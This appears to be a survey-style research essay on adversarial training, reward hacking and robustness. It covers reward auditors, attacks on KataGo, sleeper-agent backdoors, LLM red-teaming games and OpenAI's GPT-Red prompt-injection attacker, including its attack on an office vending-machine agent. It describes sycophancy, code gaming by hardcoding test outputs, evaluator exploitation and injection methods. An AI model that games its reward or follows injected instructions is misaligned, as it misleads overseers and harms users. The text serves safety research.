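Later methods have kept parts of this design. Bou and colleagues describe one called TANGO, which trains a verifier of reasoning steps alongside the generator and, like Kirchner's game, depends on known answers. The deliberate deceiver returns in work by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They start with a frozen reward model and train two further networks. The Hacker is a language model that looks for answers the reward model overrates. The Auditor estimates the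 probability $A$ that a high-scoring answer is genuine. It doesn't read the answer itself, and works instead from the reward model's internal signals as the reward model scores it. The Hacker's reward is

$$R + 0.5\log A,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, and a further penalty keeps the Hacker's writing close to normal text. The logarithm is very negative when the Auditor is confident that an answer is an exploit, so the Hacker has to find answers that fool both networks.

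The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues sort them by comparing each with two existing answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Their formula is

$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then $G=2$. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's internal signals, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does. It is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. In this example, if $C=0.25$ then $S=1.5$ and the answer looks like an exploit, but if $C=1$ then $S=0$ and it looks like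 a better version of the preferred answer.

Much like Reinforced Adversarial Learning, the game uses a rule for skipping updates, a store of old answers and a slowly averaged Auditor. After the game, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward $R \times A^2$, or $R \times A^3$ for programming tasks. An answer with $A=0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward when $A$ is squared, and one with $A=0.21$ keeps 4%.

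The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Reward with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
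| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor eliminated most of the policy's exploitation while preserving nearly all the benefits of reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's answers helped less, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the Auditor's benefit. Code gaming was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

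Freezing the Auditor reintroduces the weakness of a fixed evaluator. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can withstand the new policy because it has already faced a stronger test, a Hacker that was trying to evade it. That is plausible for exploits like those the Hacker found. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, but poorly to or from code gaming, with detection scores of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss faults that come from the human preferences themselves. If people preferred flattering answers, the Auditor would classify flattery as genuine.

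### Strengthening a reward model before freezing it

An option that needs less compute is to attack the reward model before the policy's training begins. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) alter answers with typos, word swaps and irrelevant sentences, and penalise the reward model whenever the altered answer scores higher than the original. They also train it with small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network.

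To test the result, an attacker tried to edit a bad answer until it outscored a good one, with 256 variants to try at each step and up to 512 steps. For the irrelevant sentences, an attack succeeded if adding the sentence to a good answer raised the answer's score.

| Attack | Success against original reward model | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
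| Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-looking swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The reward model had been trained against every kind of attack in the table except the natural-looking swaps, and those still nearly always worked, though they needed more edits (83 on average, compared with 49). A policy in training is more likely to find natural-looking changes than strings of typos, so this result is the most worrying one in the table for reinforcement learning.

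Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B against both kinds of reward model. A language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained with the strengthened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and answers from the other policy in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty on distance from the starting model, the result was 46.3% to 42.6%. The policies trained with strengthened reward models also stayed closer to the starting model. The gains are small but statistically significant. They suggest less exploitation but don't measure it directly, because the experiment had no independent gold score to compare with the reward.

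### What the evaluator needs to know

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. He argued that even an evaluator more capable than the system it scores can fail if it doesn't know how the system produced its output. For example, a system can easily plagiarize a story, but to catch it the evaluator may have to find the original among everything the system has read, and being a better writer doesn't help much with that search.

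The results on judge size support the claim about ability. With the same generator, a larger judge gave better training on multiplication, Countdown-Code and chemistry. The judge that matched exact checks on Countdown-Code was about 19 times the size of the generator. This is a problem for anyone training the most capable model available, who has no larger model to judge it. Kirchner's game offers some hope, because a small verifier could still be useful when the prover learned to write solutions that were easy to check.

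Those three tasks don't test the part about information, because the question and the answer together contain everything needed to check the answer. Countdown-Code could have been an exception, because the generator could edit the program that tests its solution, and a judge that saw only the arithmetic could not have detected the edit. But Bou and colleagues told the judge whether the test had changed, and they saw little cheating of this kind.

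The grant abstracts do test it, and they support Christiano's argument. No judge, whatever its size, can determine from a title and an abstract alone whether the mouse experiment happened or whether the generator borrowed passages from an older proposal. Bou and colleagues used recent grants as references to reduce the chance that the generator had already been trained on them, but the generator could still copy older ones.

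Beigi and colleagues' Auditor, which had at most 50 million parameters in the main experiments, gives some evidence that better information can make up for size. On answers that the reward model scored about equally, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. GPT-4, a far larger model, read the text and gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The comparison favours the Auditor because it had trained for this task and may have seen some of the genuine answers before. Its extra information also comes from inside the reward model, so it shows how an answer got its score, not how the policy produced it.

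Letting the evaluator read the policy's reasoning would come closer to what Christiano asked for. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) do this with a critic that scores reasoning written by experts and by the policy. They warn that if every expert example counts as good and every policy example as bad, the critic learns to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. So they also count the policy's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and they create bad examples by putting mistakes into the expert's reasoning.

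Their method beat supervised training on the expert's reasoning in seven of nine combinations of model and test, but only when they chose the best of three versions for each combination. Scoring every token usually did worse than scoring only the end of the reasoning. One model's accuracy on school mathematics was 38.4% with a score for every token, 70.1% with supervised training, and 85.8% with a single score at the end. More detailed feedback can therefore make training worse if the critic's judgments of individual steps are unreliable.

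Debate is another way to give an evaluator information it lacks. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a judge decides between them, which gives each model a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend to the judge than false ones, which may not hold if the judge can't follow or check the decisive point.

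### Could both sides settle on the same mistake?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest that when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other, the evaluator's blind spots often stabilise instead of disappearing. This is a hypothesis, and how likely it is depends on where the evaluator's training labels come from.

In Reinforced Adversarial Learning, the labels record whether each answer really came from the references. The judge isn't rewarded for accepting an exploit, so it will learn to penalise any unusual habit it can detect. This fits the grant experiment, where new features of the generated abstracts fooled the judge for a while and then stopped working, although the generator went on using some of them. An exploit lasts when the judge can't detect it, because training then pushes neither network to change. The judge may not be capable enough, as with the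 small judges on Countdown-Code, or it may lack the necessary information, as with the invented mouse experiments.

The risk is greater when the labels depend partly on the policy's own output. Fanconi and colleagues label the policy's reasoning as good whenever its final answer matches the expert's, and they acknowledge that a matching answer can hide errors. If the policy reaches the right answer through a faulty step, the critic trains on that step as an example of good reasoning and rewards the policy for repeating it. The deliberate mistakes in their other examples teach the critic to catch some faulty steps, but a fault that appears only in the policy's own correct-looking solutions could persist for as long as the two train together.

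## Does beating a training opponent make a system robust?

Beating a training opponent shows that a system can handle that opponent and close variants of it. A harder test is to freeze the system and train a new attacker against it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the board game Go, where new attackers beat every defence the researchers tried, although some defences made the attacks much harder to find. The results for language models look better, but many of them come from tests with attackers the models had already trained against.

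### Winning without playing well

An adversarial policy is trained only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies for two-player sports between simulated robots, such as one in which a robot tries to run past another. The victims had learned by self-play, training against copies of themselves or other learners. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.

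Some of these opponents never learned to block anyone. They collapsed on the ground in strange positions, and the victim still stumbled and lost. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, so the failure came mainly from seeing the opponent rather than from physical contact.

The robots played below human level, so perhaps they failed only because they weren't very good. Testing that explanation required a victim that played extremely well.

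### Beating KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo also learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

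Their training method, victim-play, differs from self-play in three ways:

- The attacker plays all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves too would teach it to imitate KataGo.
- When the attacker searches ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run the network on any position but has no access to the weights.
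- The attacker starts with random weights and would lose every game against the finished program. It therefore begins with early versions of KataGo, then moves on to later ones and to larger searches as its win rate rises.

The first attacker exploited a flaw in how KataGo played without search. KataGo would pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This attacker won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a handwritten rule against passing early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

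They repeated the training against the patched program and got a much stronger attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

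Human amateurs beat this attacker. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in other non-transitive games. In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and often until one move before the capture.

Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with.

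### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the newer networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using a ring but arranging it slightly differently.

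*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this defence in two later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. The table shows how new attackers performed against each.

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | A different attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
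| More special positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker that took no part in the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker that took no part in the rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different kind of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

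The 91% result came from a new attack in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. The researchers found this attack by training from an early version of the original attacker, when that version had not yet settled on rings. This took 6% as much computing as training the victim. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more, but the 512 visits used in this test are well above the 64 at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman.

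In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. A few months later, an attacker using a larger, oblong ring beat the new network in more than half of their games, even at 65,536 visits.

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, was meant to exhaust the possible attacks. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It could also still beat the attackers from earlier rounds.

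The last defender still lost to new attackers. One attacker, which had met none of the intermediate defenders, found yet another ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took less than 5% as much computing as the defender's. The defence did help, because at 4,096 visits the same attacker stopped improving with a win rate of only 4%, whereas the original attacker had adapted easily to larger searches by the undefended KataGo.

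That 4% could give a false impression of safety, because the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of its games against the same defender with sixteen times as much search. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight also did poorly against their own defenders, but the ninth attacker beat all three of those defenders. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck in local minima, so an attacker's poor result may not show that its defender is robust.

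The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, might learn a rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large ones. A transformer combines information from the whole board more directly. The resulting program reached about top human level but still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack. The original attacker, which had not trained against the new program, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

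These rings look much the same to a person, and a beginner who has learned to defend one can defend the others. But the networks seem to have learned each variation almost separately.

### Why self-play misses these positions

A self-play program learns from the positions that arise when it plays itself, while an attacker can take it somewhere else. Write $\rho(\pi,\pi)$ for the distribution of positions when policy $\pi$ plays itself, $\rho(\pi,\alpha)$ for the distribution when it plays attacker $\alpha$, and $\ell(s)$ for its error in position $s$. The two average errors are

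$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho(\pi,\pi)}[\ell(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho(\pi,\alpha)}[\ell(s)].$$

Training lowers only the average error on positions that arise in self-play. Suppose the program has an error of 1 on positions with a dangerous ring and 0 on all others, and one self-play position in a million contains such a ring. Its average error in training is 0.000001. If an attacker creates such a ring in half of the positions, the average error rises to 0.5, although the program hasn't changed.

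Self-play can miss this weakness because the two copies share a network, even though either could win by attacking the other's ring. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the copy that could capture it also rates the position as losing and avoids it, so the game never reveals the error. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* offers a similar explanation, that an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, the researchers consider self-play a likely one, but they haven't tested a program trained in another way.

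Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium. If players alternated colours, an equilibrium policy in Go would win at least half of its games on average against any opponent. KataGo won 2.7% against the ring attacker at 4,096 visits. Its worst-case result is therefore at least 47 percentage points below the equilibrium guarantee, even though it beats every human who plays normally. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so self-play can reach almost none of them.

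Special starting positions add rings to the first average, but only rings like those people have already found. The Go researchers think this could still work with enough variety, because defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Training against a varied population, as AlphaStar's league did, might find more of the gaps but would take more computing.

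### When only the training adversary fails

A similar problem appears when a network is trained to remove information, as Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2018 in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to convert short texts into lists of numbers useful for a main task, such as predicting sentiment. They trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same numbers, and also trained the network to make the adversary fail.

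By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, which suggested that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier to predict the attributes from the network's numbers. It did substantially better than chance across several tasks and attributes.

The adversary had been learning from an encoding that changed after every update. The network could lower the adversary's accuracy by changing how it encoded the information, without removing any of it. The new classifier learned from a fixed encoding, so it could get much closer to its best response. A training adversary that does no better than chance may therefore be as far from its best response as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network whose training cycles.

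Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that adversarial training can hide a planted behaviour in a language model instead of removing it.

### Attackers and defenders for language models

Go has clear rules for who won. With language models, a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the designers have to decide what to reward each side for. Three methods differ in how they handle these choices.

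| Method | Weights | Relation between the rewards | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model plays both roles | Zero-sum, apart from small added terms | Both roles together |
| AdvGame | Separate models | Not zero-sum | Both models together |
| MAGIC | Separate models | Zero-sum, apart from a formatting reward for the attacker | Each model in turn, with the other frozen |

All three start from a simple request, either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it while keeping its intent, and the defender answers the rewritten version.

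The zero-sum versions come with a theorem that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answers to every prompt score at least 0 on average. Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, assume that a plain refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores below 0. The defender's overall average at equilibrium must then be at least 0, since it could get 0 by refusing everything. If any prompt gave a lower average, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the pair wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

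*MAGIC* points out that a defender can have a high average score and still give some harmful answers. For example, on a prompt that the attacker never sends, it could give a good answer worth +1 nine times in ten and a harmful one worth −1 the tenth time, for an average of 0.8. *MAGIC* therefore uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since the defender can always refuse, any answer it might give in this equilibrium scores at least 0.

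Both theorems describe an equilibrium that training may never reach, and both define safety by the reward model's score. If the reward model rates a harmful answer as safe, that answer counts as safe under the guarantee. The Go results suggest that training can end far from an equilibrium, since KataGo had an equally reassuring guarantee from the theory of self-play.

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, partly to save compute. Liu and colleagues rescale the learning signals for each role separately so that the model can learn from opposite rewards. *MAGIC* argues that opposite objectives still pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduces AdvGame, adds that a model able to write attacks on request can't be a safe defender.

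AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. It rewards the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. If the attacker received the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal.

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam reduced attack success rates by up to 95% on models that already had ordinary safety training. An attacker trained against a frozen defender settled on a few patterns, and Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied. *MAGIC* reports better defence without a loss of helpfulness. The most direct comparison comes from the AdvGame experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on fixed sets of attacks. It includes results for versions of AdvGame with one part changed.

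| Model or training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, trained with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Main version, attacker doesn't improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Main version, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Main version, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

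The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam and differs from it mainly in using separate weights and different rewards. Its advantage is clear on WildJailbreak and small on the other two tests. Most of the remaining improvement in the main version came from having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, and from having slowly averaged copies of the models write the attacks and answers used in training.

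Training the attacker also helped, since attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded nearly twice as often without it. But removing either the comparisons or the averaging hurt the defender more on every test, so a strong opponent helped it less than a reliable judge or stable training did.

AdvGame's results were less favourable on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It again beat Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but on DAN it let through 42.0% of attacks, while Self-RedTeam let through 32.3%. Both methods also made the model refuse more. On harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble attacks, the share it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% with AdvGame and to 72.8% with Self-RedTeam.

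The AdvGame researchers then ran three attack programs that adjust their attempts to the model under test. These succeeded against their Qwen defender 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of the time, up from the 4.7% in the table. The highest rate came from a program that writes unreadable text, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training. That program succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam, at 23.4%, but the other two succeeded 37.2% and 40.3% of the time. AdvGame's training therefore protected well against attackers other than its own, but less well against unreadable text.

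### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The largest published experiment of this kind used GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. It concentrates on prompt injections, instructions that a third party places in text a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. A model that follows them may leak private data or damage files while doing an innocent task for its user.

The paper *GPT-Red* describes this training loop:

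1. A program chooses a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses a harmful goal and a single place in the task where the attacker may change what the defender reads.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. Only its final version counts.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. These earn a reward of 0.
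5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The defender has to finish its task, so it can't get a full reward by refusing everything. OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from ones it already used to train its models' ordinary skills. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

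In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often came to use only a small class of attacks, much as a generator does against a fixed discriminator. OpenAI also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn. This attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against models it hadn't trained against, and its attacks were more likely to become repetitive.

Using many defenders with different strengths reduced the narrowing. An attack that works on one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker earns more reward by testing each defender and adapting to it. In one run with nine frozen defenders, OpenAI tested attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each defender.

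Training both sides didn't produce obvious cycling. On one set of tasks, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old and new. Defenders also became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed model instructed to attack them.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a 2025 competition in which human testers had written prompt injections. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

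Some of this lead comes from repeated practice against the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people without that practice and much better with it, though still worse than GPT-Red. According to the paper, people may also find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red could also attack a system outside OpenAI's training setup. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office for Andon Labs, a company that tests such agents. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of the machine, and GPT-Red then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

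### How robust is GPT-5.6?

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training its next model, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's results on several later tests varied widely.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, placed in messages to the model | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Below 23% |
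| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correction of one grading error |

The 23% figure comes from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), which adds that more than 90% of the same attacks had worked on GPT-5, released eleven months earlier. Tests that use only the strongest attacks give higher success rates than tests that count every attempt. The 11% to 50% range covers several such tests, including attacks on coding agents, a domain OpenAI had left out of the robustness training. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't refuse more legitimate requests.

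These are large improvements, and the results on unfamiliar tasks are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something more general than a list of attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks before GPT-Red tested it. The comparable result in Go is a defender's record against the attacker it has just trained with. Defenders often won more than 95% of those games, but the next attacker still beat them.

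GPT-Red is a tougher test than a fixed list of attacks, because it can try an attack on GPT-5.6, read the response and revise. This is similar to how the attacker in Go searches ahead with its victim's network. But GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it hasn't learned over many thousands of attempts what works on GPT-5.6. Further training of this kind raised the Go attacker's win rate against the patched KataGo from almost nothing to 47%.

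GPT-5.6's perfect score on the human-written attacks is useful because those attacks come from a separate source. But people wrote them for older models and couldn't revise them after GPT-5.6 resisted, and the Go experiments showed that fixed attacks are easy to defend against. People had also succeeded in far fewer of these scenarios than GPT-Red when both attacked GPT-5.1. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against people who could keep revising their attacks.

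Small success rates also add up. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the figure for the competition scenarios at about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.038)^n,$$

which is about 50% after 18 attempts and 98% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent. If the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, an attacker could try the others hundreds of times without success, while those few would be much more dangerous than the average suggests.

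GPT-Red also trained less on images, on attacks spread over a conversation, and on getting models to answer forbidden requests. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is still weak at attacks that need several exchanges, which human attackers handle easily, and that people can find attacks it misses. OpenAI has GPT-Red look for variations on some of the attacks that people find.

### Testing with a fresh attacker

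To test GPT-5.6 the way the Go researchers tested KataGo, researchers would freeze the model and train a new attacker that hadn't contributed to the model's training. They would then measure how the attacker's success rate grows with its computing power and number of attempts. They would need several attackers with different starting points, because some attackers in the Go experiments got stuck against defenders that others could beat. They would also need to keep the successful attacks out of the model's training until the test was over.

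This would take a lot of computing, which offers some protection. The Go researchers count it as one form of robustness if an attacker needs a large amount of computing to succeed. By that standard, even their failed defences helped. OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red internal, and its researchers told MIT Technology Review that training an equivalent would be difficult for anyone else.

But an attack that takes a lot of computing to discover can be easy to use. One Go player learned the ring attack by studying game records, and others soon used it against several programs. Finding an attack may not even require training with a lot of computing. MIT Technology Review reports that researchers unconnected to OpenAI found an attack very similar to one of GPT-Red's at around the same time, as part of a winning hackathon entry.

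## Is it dangerous to build an AI whose aim is a high score from an evaluator?

Building an AI that aims for a high score from an evaluator is dangerous if the AI searches widely enough to find the evaluator's mistakes. It is less clear that training against an evaluator produces an AI with that aim. Trained systems often aim at something else, which may be no safer, and a flawed evaluator can make the training go wrong whichever aim the system ends up with.

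### The argument, premise by premise

The AI researcher Alex Turner made the case against such systems in 2022. His example is an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One part of it, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the evaluator, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose the designers succeed completely in making the actor aim at high scores. Turner's argument then runs as follows:

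1. The actor cares only about the score. It prefers a plan that scores 10 to one that scores 9, even if only the second would produce any diamonds.
2. Some plans score highly because the evaluator misjudges them. When plans can be long and can include almost any action, some of these mistakes outscore every plan that really makes diamonds.
3. A more capable actor considers more plans and understands the evaluator better, so it is more likely to find these mistakes.
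4. A capable enough actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the evaluator.

The second premise has to hold even for very good evaluators. Turner imagines a panel of people who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. He argues that some long sequence of actions would still impair their judgement as they studied it and lead them to give it an enormous score. A simpler evaluator might count the diamonds a plan would leave in the world in 100 years. The AI could then arrange for a great many diamonds to exist only on that date.

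A little arithmetic shows why the amount of search matters. Suppose one plan in a billion fools the evaluator. An actor that considers $n$ plans at random finds at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^n.$$

If one plan in a billion fools the evaluator, the chance that a random search finds at least one such plan is about one in a million for 1,000 plans, 63% for a billion, and nearly 100% for ten billion. Complex tasks have far more possible plans than this. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans, and 100 billion of them would fool the evaluator. An actor that has learned how the evaluator works wouldn't search at random, so it would need to consider far fewer plans to find one.

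Choosing the highest of many estimates also favors estimates that are too high, which is why critics overestimate the value of the actions their actors choose. Statisticians can correct for this by trusting very high estimates less, based on prior beliefs about how much true values and errors vary. Turner replies that those beliefs contain errors too, and that a wide enough search will find plans that exploit them.

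Other repairs have similar problems. If the AI accepts any plan above some threshold instead of the highest-scoring one, the plans that fool the evaluator still pass. If the designers cap the score at 1, bad plans may tie with good ones. They could have the evaluator reject anything suspicious, but then it has to recognise every suspicious plan, which is the original problem.

The argument doesn't apply to every evaluator. One that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else can't be fooled, but its designers must already know the plan they want. An AI that can only choose between a few actions also has little opportunity to exploit anything. Turner's argument concerns an AI that is supposed to find plans people couldn't devise themselves.

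The attacks on KataGo and the over-optimisation of reward models both support the second premise, but they don't prove that every realistic evaluator has exploitable mistakes. Turner's personal estimate is about 95% that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar ability, and about 90% if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the actor. An evaluator also only has to be good enough that the particular actor it faces can't find its mistakes.

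### Training with an evaluator is a different matter

Turner's argument is about what the finished system aims at when it makes decisions. He doesn't object to using an evaluator in training, and for the diamond AI he suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds.

We can say a system aims at something if its choices depend on its predictions about that thing. Suppose two language models are trained against a reward model that overrates references. One has learned to add references to its answers, while the other has learned to predict which answers the reward model will score highly and write those. During training their answers look the same. But if a developer tells both that the reward model now scores answers lower for having references, the first will keep adding them and the second will stop. Both models are over-optimised, but Turner's argument applies only to the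 second, which aims at a high score.

He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares about choosing whatever plan she would rate highest. Both boys study at first. But the second boy gradually learns how his mother judges plans, including that she has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near him. As he understands her judgement better, the boy studies less and spends more time around the gym.

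The same distinction applies to actor-critic methods. An actor usually doesn't use its critic when choosing actions, because the critic has already had its effect by changing the actor's weights during training. Suppose a critic would give a very high value to making counterfeit money, but the actor never came across counterfeiting in training. The critic's mistake never produced a gradient towards counterfeiting, so the actor has no particular tendency to try it.

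This protects the actor only from the critic's mistakes that didn't come up in training. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, its gradients push the actor towards blue diamonds more strongly than towards others. A capable actor that later finds a tin of blue paint might start painting its diamonds. It would have learned the critic's mistake without aiming for a high score from the critic.

A system can behave like Turner's actor even when no part of it aims for a high score. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the language model only writes answers, but picking the highest-scoring one from a large enough number will select an answer that the reward model overrates.

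### Would a direct goal be safer?

Turner's alternative is an AI that aims at diamonds themselves. It would still predict the results of its plans, but a plan that only fooled it into predicting diamonds would fail by the AI's own standards, because the plan would produce none.

He also argues that a direct goal can be slightly wrong without much harm. One student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. An evaluator's errors matter much more when an actor searches for the highest score, because a single badly overrated plan is enough to mislead the actor.

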